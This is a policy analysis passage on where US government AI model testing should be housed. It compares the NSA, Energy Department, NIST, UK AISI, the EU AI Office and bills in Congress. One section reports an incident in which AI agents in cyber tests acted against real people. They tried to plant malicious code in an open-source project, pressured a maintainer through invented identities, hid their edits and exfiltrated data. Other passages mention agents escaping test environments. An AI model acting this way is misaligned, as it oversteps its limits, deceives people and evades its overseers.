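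| Decide that a model is "covered" | The NSA's director | National cyber director, science adviser, CISA's director, others in the Pentagon |
| Give the government early access | The developer, if it chooses | Nobody |
| Select "trusted partners" for early access | The developer and the government together | Nobody |

NIST has a say in how the benchmark works, but the order does not require the NSA's director to consult it about which models are covered. The order is also unclear about what the director decides. It tells the three departments to determine the threshold for a covered model, then gives "such a determination" to the director, which could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether each model is covered, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' complaint that one official sets the standard and applies it depends on reading the phrase as both.

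The access period lasts up to 30 days and comes before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids, so it may end some time before public release. Officials can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the section doesn't require officials to publish anything or developers to fix what officials find. The clause against mandatory licensing applies only to section 3, so it did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic the same month.

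In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien collect criticisms of the order from staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that broadly welcomed it. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order's benchmark. So might a model that a company kept for its own use, even though companies often use their strongest models internally long before release. The order gives outside evaluators no role, and some who already work with developers have struggled to reach conclusions in the time given. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear who has the resources to build the benchmark.

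### A framework that few people have read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date (reported by Wang, 2026, in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). By September, large AI companies had read the unpublished document but most open-source developers had not, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

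Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act in August and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the science adviser's office released 132 pages, almost all of them blanked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces some of them. On 30 October the government withheld another 60 pages in full. Its list of those records includes a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). The government cited exemptions for classified material, information that other laws protect, and privileged internal documents.

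A seven-page document has little room for test procedures, so the details are probably in other documents or left to officials' judgement. Keeping the benchmark's questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model on them and a foreign government could learn from them what worries the NSA. These reasons for secrecy apply much less to rules such as how long a review lasts or how a company can dispute a finding.

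In practice, the process may be less voluntary than the order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime and approves of it. The account names no models and does not identify its sources, so it is hard to assess. If it is right, the government has something close to licensing, but without published criteria or decisions that a company could challenge in court.

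### The NSA's abilities and its two missions

Few would dispute that the NSA has the skills to test models for hacking. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to attack top models in tests and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. That probably underrates the staff of the Commerce Department's testing centre, but the centre has far fewer people than the tens of thousands who work at the NSA's headquarters compound in Maryland. The NSA knows which attacks foreign governments use, so it can judge whether a model's trick is new to those governments or only to the public. It also hires outside the ordinary civil-service process, and its recruits already need clearances for their other work.

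The NSA is eager to host AI testing. Its deputy director said in August that it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency also wants to use them. Its cybersecurity chief said that AI can speed up analysis that takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*). A presidential memorandum issued three days after the June order directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Being a customer gives the NSA a reason to find out whether a model is reliable, but also to stay on good terms with its developer.

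A more serious conflict, which predates AI, is that the NSA both protects military and classified government systems and breaks into foreign ones. Americans and foreigners use much of the same software, so when NSA staff find a flaw, they can report it to the manufacturer or keep it for spying. They would face the same choice if a model they were testing found a flaw in a widely used router.

Several agencies weigh the interests of spies and defenders when the government decides whether to disclose a software flaw. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure does not show how long the agency used flaws before disclosing them or how dangerous the other 9% were. Former employees told *The Washington Post* that the NSA had exploited one Windows flaw for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after losing control of the tool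 that used the flaw. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, and the next month criminals or spies used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The case also weakens the argument that unreleased models would be safe with the NSA, because a copy of one would be at least as attractive to thieves as a hacking tool.

### Splitting, merging and partly splitting again

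After Edward Snowden's leaks, President Obama appointed a five-member review group that included a former acting director of the CIA. In December 2013 it advised moving the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Pentagon. The group thought that staff who had found a way into a system would be reluctant to see anyone patch it. It also noted, consistent with Biber's argument about measurable goals, that a successful intrusion produces intelligence that senior managers see, while steady defensive work offers few dramatic successes.

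One objection to separating attack and defence is that both need the same knowledge. The review group answered that the two agencies could keep close technical ties, but the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, thought the two sides could only work closely within a single organisation. In 2016 he merged the defensive directorate with the much larger signals-intelligence directorate. In the model of divided effort, they disagreed about whether the two tasks compete, as the review group thought, or help each other, as Rogers did.

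Three years later his successor, General Paul Nakasone, partly reversed the merger by creating a Cybersecurity Directorate with its own head. It opened in October 2019, and in January 2020 the NSA publicly took credit, for the first time, for reporting a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft. The agency then set up a centre outside its headquarters fence for working with companies, so that visitors would not need clearances to enter, and added an AI Security Center there in 2023.

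Nobody has measured whether any of these arrangements made American networks safer. But soon after merging the two missions, the NSA decided that defence needed its own leader and public face, which suggests that the review group was right about defensive work losing attention. The 2019 change did not settle which mission takes priority when they conflict. The head of the Cybersecurity Directorate reports to the NSA's director, who also leads the spying. Since 2010, the NSA's director has also commanded the military's hacking force, US Cyber Command. An AI testing unit at the NSA would probably have the same boss. The president can also remove the director, as Trump did in April 2025 when he dismissed General Timothy Haugh without giving a public reason.

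### Britain's public-facing centre

Britain kept signals intelligence and cyber defence in one agency but gave the defenders a separate identity. In October 2016 it opened the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as part of GCHQ, its signals-intelligence agency. The centre absorbed GCHQ's defensive arm and several smaller government teams. It has its own chief executive and an office in central London, rather than at GCHQ's headquarters in Cheltenham, and it publishes advice for everyone from banks to schools. It does not regulate companies, so it relies on them to seek its help voluntarily.

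The NCSC has taken several steps to earn companies' trust. It brings in part-time staff from industry, and it has promised not to share what a company tells it in confidence with the data-protection regulator without first seeking the company's consent. In 2018, GCHQ also published its rules for handling software flaws. By default it discloses the flaws, and the NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees the decisions. The NSA provides the secretariat for the American process.

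The NCSC has had some success in getting hosting companies to remove fraudulent websites. Britain's share of the world's phishing sites fell from over 5% in mid-2016 to around 2% two years later. These are the NCSC's own figures, and criminals may have moved their sites abroad, but the companies cooperated with a body they knew belonged to a spy agency.

The NCSC has also overseen product testing that resembles AI evaluation. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, paid for a laboratory in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined its source code. The NCSC's chief executive chaired the laboratory's oversight board, which published annual reports. In 2019 the board described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering and could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. An intelligence agency can therefore publish unflattering test results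 about a company that has given it confidential access. But Huawei was a foreign supplier under political suspicion, so GCHQ had little to lose by publishing, as is true of the Commerce Department when it reports on Chinese AI models.

Trust has been weakest over encryption, where GCHQ has the most at stake. In 2018 the NCSC's technical director and a senior GCHQ codebreaker proposed that messaging companies could secretly add an official to an encrypted conversation. Forty-seven signatories, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, objected in a letter that this would undermine users' security. In early 2025, after the British government reportedly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted backups, the NCSC's advice that lawyers turn on Apple's strongest encryption disappeared from its website.

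Companies also still leave many attacks unreported. In 2023 the NCSC and the data-protection regulator said they were increasingly concerned about unreported incidents, though embarrassment and fear of lawsuits probably explain more of this silence than distrust of GCHQ does. The British arrangement seems to work well for jobs that GCHQ has no reason to obstruct, which would include most tests of an AI model's safeguards but not tests of whether the model can break encryption.

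### The reported request to pause research

A test of that second kind became news in December 2026, when *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to confine further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the account, which relied on unnamed sources. VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration more generally and adds that Google had told officials of similar but lesser progress. It is unclear whether all the companies complied.

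Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used encryption while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. They also said they had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods. They endorsed a cryptographer's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) says the NSA pushed back against the reports on 8 December. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had made the request. The NSA could truthfully deny slowing AI in general even if it had asked for a pause in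 one kind of research.

A purely defensive agency might have made the same request. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work, and replacing the encryption in banks, phones and power stations takes years. An agency that reads foreign messages also benefits from knowing about a weakness that its targets don't know about. But the public evidence counts against that motive here, because on 2 December the NSA urged everyone to move to newer encryption that does not share the weaknesses. It probably would not have encouraged its targets to switch if it mainly wanted to exploit them.

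Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses by checking what their models could do, so pausing the research would also have paused some of the testing. If the NSA hosted the government's tests, the same director could decide whether to run an evaluation, who could learn the result and whether to keep any flaw it exposed secret. NIST would also have had reasons for caution, but it does not spy on anyone, and it writes the encryption standards that people would need to switch to. It also learned from Dual_EC_DRBG how much damage suspicion of the NSA's motives can do.

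### What the Energy Department's laboratories can do

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. A group that includes the University of California runs Los Alamos, and a subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia. These 16 are federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), non-government bodies that do research for a sponsoring agency under long-term contract. Their employees are not civil servants, so the laboratories can pay more than the federal scale allows, which would ease one of the main difficulties of testing AI inside NIST.

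The Energy Department's laboratories at Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne also had the three fastest supercomputers on the November 2025 Top500 list, which ranks machines by their speed on a standard calculation. Testers would have to share them with weapons designers and other scientists, who already compete for time. But the laboratories know how to run large models securely. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists at three weapons laboratories to use.

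The Energy Department's hardest asset to copy is its knowledge of nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out from public sources. If an AI company's model gives a dimension for a bomb component, the company's engineers cannot tell whether the figure is right, and a weapons designer who can tell is not allowed to confirm it to them, because doing so would reveal the secret. Only somebody with the right clearance can grade the model's answers, and the company may learn only that it should block a certain type of question.

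Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, started such tests in 2024. They have not published what the models could do, but in August 2025 Anthropic described a filter that came out of the work. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could share without disclosing secrets, and Anthropic used them to train software that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. On about 300 artificial prompts, the filter caught roughly 95% of the dangerous questions and raised no false alarms.

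The absence of false alarms among the 300 prompts is encouraging but not conclusive. Even if all 300 had been harmless, zero false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, or up to 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. The test also measured only how well the filter works, so it doesn't show how dangerous the model would be without it.

The laboratories could test more than nuclear knowledge. In 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of how models might help people with biological laboratory work. Christopher Covino, a researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, argues that the laboratories have the expertise and test facilities to develop AI for the equipment that controls power grids and similar systems. In 2007 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it commands over a network. Testers would learn more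 there than in a simulated office about whether an AI agent could do the same.

### The department's own stake in AI

The Energy Department is also one of the government's main promoters of AI. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which directs the department to link its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into a single research platform. The aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and set a 270-day deadline for showing that the platform could work on at least one problem.

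In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations to help with the mission. Five of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, are among the developers whose models the department would most need to test. The department has also offered federal land at four of its sites for private AI data centres, and chipmakers are helping it build new supercomputers.

The Energy Department's conflict of interest differs from that of the Commerce Department, which wants American companies to sell their products. The Energy Department uses those products and would suffer if they failed. A weapons laboratory that relies on a model has good reason to check whether it makes up results or leaks data, so using models and testing them may support each other here. The two tasks are more likely to conflict when a test finds a danger to outsiders, such as the ability to design pathogens,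 and dealing with it would delay a model that the Genesis Mission needs. The Atomic Energy Commission, whose reactor development work the department inherited, put off safety experiments in a similar position.

The laboratories' contractors do not fully solve this problem. The Federation of American Scientists recommends FFRDCs as assessors partly because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. It names four centres that work mainly for the Pentagon, and would leave final decisions to cleared federal officials. This argument is weaker for Energy's laboratories, which are building their research platform with the developers. One of the four centres, the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre for communications and computing, is independent of companies but sponsored by the NSA, so it would be an odd choice to check the NSA's work.

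Congress has also tried before to protect a technical body inside the Energy Department, with poor results. After security failures at the weapons laboratories, it set up the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in 2000 as a semi-autonomous agency with its own administrator. In 2014 an advisory panel that Congress had requested concluded that the experiment had failed. The department's headquarters and the NNSA had overlapping staffs who could each hold up work, and it was often unclear who had the final say. The importance of nuclear weapons also didn't protect NNSA employees from federal job cuts. In February 2025 the department dismissed about 300 of them, then hurriedly took most of them back.

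A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the Energy Department a compulsory AI testing programme. The department's knowledge of weapons makes it necessary to some tests whether or not the bill passes. But that knowledge is not a reason for it to also test whether a model deceives its users or helps criminals write fake invoices, because weapons designers have no special insight into either.

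### Borrowing experts through TRAINS

The government can already draw on these agencies' knowledge without moving the tests. In November 2024 the Commerce Department's AI centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members included the NSA and the Pentagon's AI office, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. Each was to lend experts and equipment, help develop new tests, and take part in joint risk assessments and mock attacks on models.

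This arrangement suits AI testing, which spans many fields. A nuclear physicist can grade a model's answers for a week and return to Los Alamos without giving the lab control over the hacking or biology tests. The chair can also combine the results, which matters when a model is mediocre at hacking but alarmingly good at chemistry.

The weakness is that the experts' own agencies still pay and promote them, and can recall them when something more urgent comes up. If Wilson's account of agency culture is right, few ambitious people at the NSA would build a career on helping the Commerce Department. Commerce's small testing centre has little to offer in return and cannot order a larger agency to provide anyone. Agencies may also keep classified findings to themselves, leaving the chair to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence.

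Very little about the taskforce's output is public. NIST's announcement, last updated in May 2026, lists no completed assessments. Some of the work is presumably classified, and some may have gone into the evaluations that the Commerce Department's centre had completed by then. VandeHei reports that the AI companies told both the NSA and the centre about their progress on encryption, so the two hear about at least some of the same discoveries.

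The June 2026 order is a poor sign for the standing of the TRAINS taskforce. It called for a new classified process involving the NSA, CISA and NIST, but did not mention the taskforce, even though all three agencies already had people serving on it or chairing it. The order gave the NSA and CISA leading roles and NIST only a consultative one, although NIST's own centre had been running the taskforce for eighteen months.

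## Where have other governments put AI testing?

The Commerce Department's centre borrows many of its specialists from larger agencies, whereas UK AISI set out to hire its own. UK AISI grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the speed of progress had surprised even the company heads.

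In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government in Britain gave a new AI taskforce £100 million and put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of it. Hogarth reported directly to Sunak. He had been an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the taskforce. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

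### Pay, spies and a new name

The institute pays technical staff an allowance on top of a civil-service salary. The top package in its job advertisements has been £145,000, made up of a £68,770 salary and a £76,230 allowance. Many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some of them call a government "tour of duty". The allowance reduces how much they give up, but it is probably enough only because they believe in the job, which fits Wilson's account of mission. Many may also return to the companies they have been testing.

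Other staff come from the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in September 2025, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ. The institute works with the security agencies and shares some of its research only with them and certain companies. Britain's testers therefore have some of the secret knowledge that NIST has to get from elsewhere, without being part of an intelligence agency.

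The institute still had a link to the prime minister after it moved into a department. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This gave the prime minister quick access to test results. But Leung also helped to set up AI Growth Zones, where the government encourages companies to build data centres, so the same person was testing the industry and helping it expand.

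In February 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". The institute was to concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A minister told Parliament that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Critics suspected that Britain was trying to please the Trump administration, which had just attacked AI safety at the Paris summit. But a narrower remit gives a technical body some protection from the kind of dispute that hurt CISA. The institute still did some research on politics, including a later study showing that chatbots can change people's political opinions.

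### The department that disappeared

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the institute's host department within days. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reports that he merged most of it with the business department and gave digital policy to the culture department. Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) describes responsibility for technology as scattered across government. Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) reports that in September ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to a new one.

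UK AISI probably now answers to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. By September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had written to a parliamentary committee from the Cabinet Office (Narayan, 2026), and the Cabinet Office announced Leung's change of job. In late October, however, the institute's website still listed the abolished department as its host.

No law protects the institute from this sort of change. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes making the testing institute an independent body at arm's length from ministers, though not a regulator. A new prime minister could then reorganise a department without having to decide where to move the testers.

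### Money, staff and credited findings

Two estimates of how much larger UK AISI's budget is than CAISI's imply nearly the same British figure. ABC News's ratio of eight to one implies about $80 million a year, and Transformer's ratio of almost six to one implies just under $90 million. The range in pounds is roughly £60 million to £67 million.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | $80–90 million | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan |
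| Staff | About 100 | Less than a third as many |
| Vulnerabilities credited in developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | Several | None |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |

UK AISI has more than $800,000 a year per employee, while CAISI has $300,000 to $450,000 or slightly more. UK AISI can spend much of the difference on computing, which affects how much danger a test can find.

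The gap in credited findings is large, but credits are an incomplete record of what testers find, because developers write the reports and decide whom to credit. CAISI also gives developers its results in confidence, and some of its work is classified. It can find serious faults. In September 2025, OpenAI credited it with discovering two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. A team three times as large should find more, whichever department it belongs to.

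The British institute has also had good access at times. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. But by September Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly declining to submit new models. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of a legal right to examine models and of a power to halt their deployment.

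The AI Security Institute has not asked for such powers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers and wants to help the industry agree on good practice. That may keep it on good terms with companies, but it leaves the institute dependent on persuading either them or the prime minister.

The institute has been persuading the prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to him that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. The letter also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published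 it that afternoon. In the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he proposes that independent experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories.

Less than six months earlier, American officials had told CAISSI to stop publishing its model reviews, so the contrast is sharp. But Burnham had already decided to make AI the top priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and the warning helped him make the case for that. Lutnick was just as happy to publicise CAISSI's report on DeepSeek. A government's willingness to publish matters most when the finding embarrasses it, and UK AISI had faced that situation in the summer.

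### A test that reached real people

In late July 2026, the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure models' hacking ability. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in total, and asked each to solve a security challenge. As was common practice, the testers had given the models open internet access, which a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

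The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in ten of the runs, AI agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs were not fully independent, though, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

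In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

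On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped everything within about an hour. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the runs live. Some instructions were also faulty and made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits. The institute acknowledged that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

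The AI Security Institute removed what the agent had left on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, and informed GitHub and others who had been affected. It also arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to review the incident. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months while staff added tighter internet controls and live monitoring with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The reported refusals by Anthropic and OpenAI came during this pause, but the timing alone does not show that the incident caused them.

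The institute's researchers then repeated the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Testers therefore can't rely on a model to recognise whether its targets are real.

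A hacking test can harm people outside the agency, whereas a benchmark of exam questions can do little more than embarrass it. The host therefore needs security staff who can stop a test at once, lawyers, and a minister prepared to explain what happened. UK AISI's staff caught the problem a week after Burnham abolished its department, so the upheaval does not seem to have slowed them much. A unit with 30 people would find it harder to spare several teams for two months of repairs.

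The institute published an unflattering account of its mistakes within weeks, which is better evidence of candour than the letter to Burnham. It was slower to answer questions in person. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting had still not been confirmed after almost two months.

### The European Union's regulator

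The European Union combined AI testing with enforcement. In 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office inside its digital policy department, DG CNECT. The department also pays for supercomputers that European start-ups can use and encourages businesses to adopt AI. The AI Office helps with both, so it has the full dual mandate that CAISSI lacks.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing to let it examine a model, which neither UK AISI nor CAISSI can do.

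These evaluations are meant for investigations, not for routine checks before release. The Commission may order one if a developer's documents do not show whether it is complying, or to investigate a serious risk, for instance after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. It can ask for access through the model's ordinary interface or for the source code. Developers carry out the routine tests themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice under which they report the results to the AI Office.

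The Commission can also appoint outside experts to test a model. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million, roughly what Congress gives CAISI in a year, for help evaluating risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Hiring contractors avoids the problem of civil-service pay, but the AI Office still needs enough experts of its own to recognise a poor test. Unlike Boeing's representatives, the contractors are not employed by the company they examine. But some evaluators also do work for developers and may not want to offend them.

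As of early December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked the companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think the companies' testing falls under the AI Act's research exemption. If the lawyers are right, the Commission cannot use its legal powers, the strongest of any government tester, on the kind of incident that currently worries governments most.

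### Japan, Singapore and France

Japan, Singapore, France, Britain, the United States and the EU all belong to an international network of ten testing bodies. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026.

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body under the economy ministry. That ministry also housed the nuclear regulator before the Fukushima accident, but the AI institute has no power over companies. The institute had about 30 staff in late 2025, when the government promised to double that number and eventually reach about 200. It is best known for its guidance on how to evaluate AI systems and how to attack them in tests.

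Singapore assigned AI testing to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which started in 2022 with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology in general. A university can hire researchers without following civil-service rules and has little reason to hide a result, but it has no authority over developers and little access to secrets. The centre has concentrated on problems that larger testers might overlook. In 2025 it helped Japan and other members of the network test two models in ten languages, and they found that safeguards were often slightly weaker in languages other than English.

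France set up its institute, INESIA, in January 2025 by linking four existing bodies that work on cybersecurity, computer science, measurement and digital regulation, without creating a new agency. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security leads INESIA together with the economy ministry. The experts stay with their own employers, so INESIA has no staff total to compare with Britain's. The arrangement resembles the TRAINS taskforce, except that a body close to the prime minister coordinates it. So far INESIA has mainly contributed research and taken part in the network's joint tests.

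### How much the host explains

The British institute has done better than the American one on most visible measures. Its host may be one reason, but the institute also has at least five times the money and three times the staff, and it has worked for prime ministers who wanted to hear from it. With so few countries to compare and so many differences between them, no calculation could separate these causes.

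Changes within each country are a little more informative. In the United States, the testers stayed in NIST when the president changed, but they almost stopped publishing tests of American models. In Britain, the institute lost its host department but kept much the same funding and purpose, and it continued to publish. Both changes suggest that political support matters more than the host. However, the British evidence covers less than five months, and the institute may yet suffer from losing a department whose staff knew its work.

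UK AISI's job is also easier because the developers it tests are mostly American or Chinese, apart from Google DeepMind, which is based in London. A bad result for OpenAI does not hurt a leading British company. British ministers still have reasons to stay on good terms with American developers. The October package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) included an extra £120 million for the institute and a new biosecurity laboratory, for which OpenAI and Anthropic are to help provide up to £200 million in free use of their models. But an American institute with the same staff and budget would be testing companies whose success its own government wants to promote.

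## How do the proposed American hosts compare?

Most of the bills in Congress would keep AI testing in the Commerce Department, even though part of the department's job is to help the tested companies sell their products. One bill would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. Outside Congress, people have suggested federally funded research centres and an independent agency. Meanwhile, the administration has been bringing the testers closer to the White House without legislation.

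### Three bills and a draft

H.R. 9363, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte (R-California), would give CAISSI a basis in law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep the centre in NIST and have it test models by voluntary agreement. Its director could publish the results but would have no regulatory power. The director would also take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council. A channel like that might have helped in June 2026, when the centre's tests had little influence on the Anthropic decision.

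The bill's confidentiality clause could matter as much as its choice of host. The centre would need a company's consent to publish information the company gave it, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the related activity. This should make companies more willing to share. But if a developer gave the centre alarming results from its own biology tests, the Commerce Department's export-control staff would apparently have to find other evidence before acting.

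The House science committee approved the bill unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Obernolte called the bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He also proposed removing the 15-person limit on experts the centre could hire outside the normal pay rules. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, ABC News reports. OpenAI may want a competent tester, but a well-funded voluntary tester also suits developers better than a compulsory one.

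Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader draft on 4 June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Commerce Secretary to set up the centre but does not require it to be in NIST. The secretary could leave it there or put it beside the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. The draft gives the director 27 duties, including listing occupations that need AI training and studying how AI could fight fraud. If Wilson and Biber are right about agencies with many jobs, some of these duties would get little attention, and testing could be one of them because it is harder to measure than most.

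One of those duties is to license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to check how developers manage catastrophic risks. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

In July, Obernolte and Trahan developed the auditing idea further with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. Their *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license the auditors. Obernolte wants to protect people from catastrophic risk while giving developers clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a committee session on the bill in September. After OpenAI's agents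 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, he wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Energy Department bill, S. 2938. They want Congress to have test data before it decides how to regulate. In 2023 they proposed an independent body to license AI, and they may see the Energy Department as a temporary host for testing. Under their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the energy secretary would recommend a permanent system, possibly with a new agency.

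| | H.R. 9363 | Great American draft | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | NIST | Commerce, place unspecified | Energy Department |
| Government access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Money | $20 million a year | $100 million a year, plus fees | No sum given |
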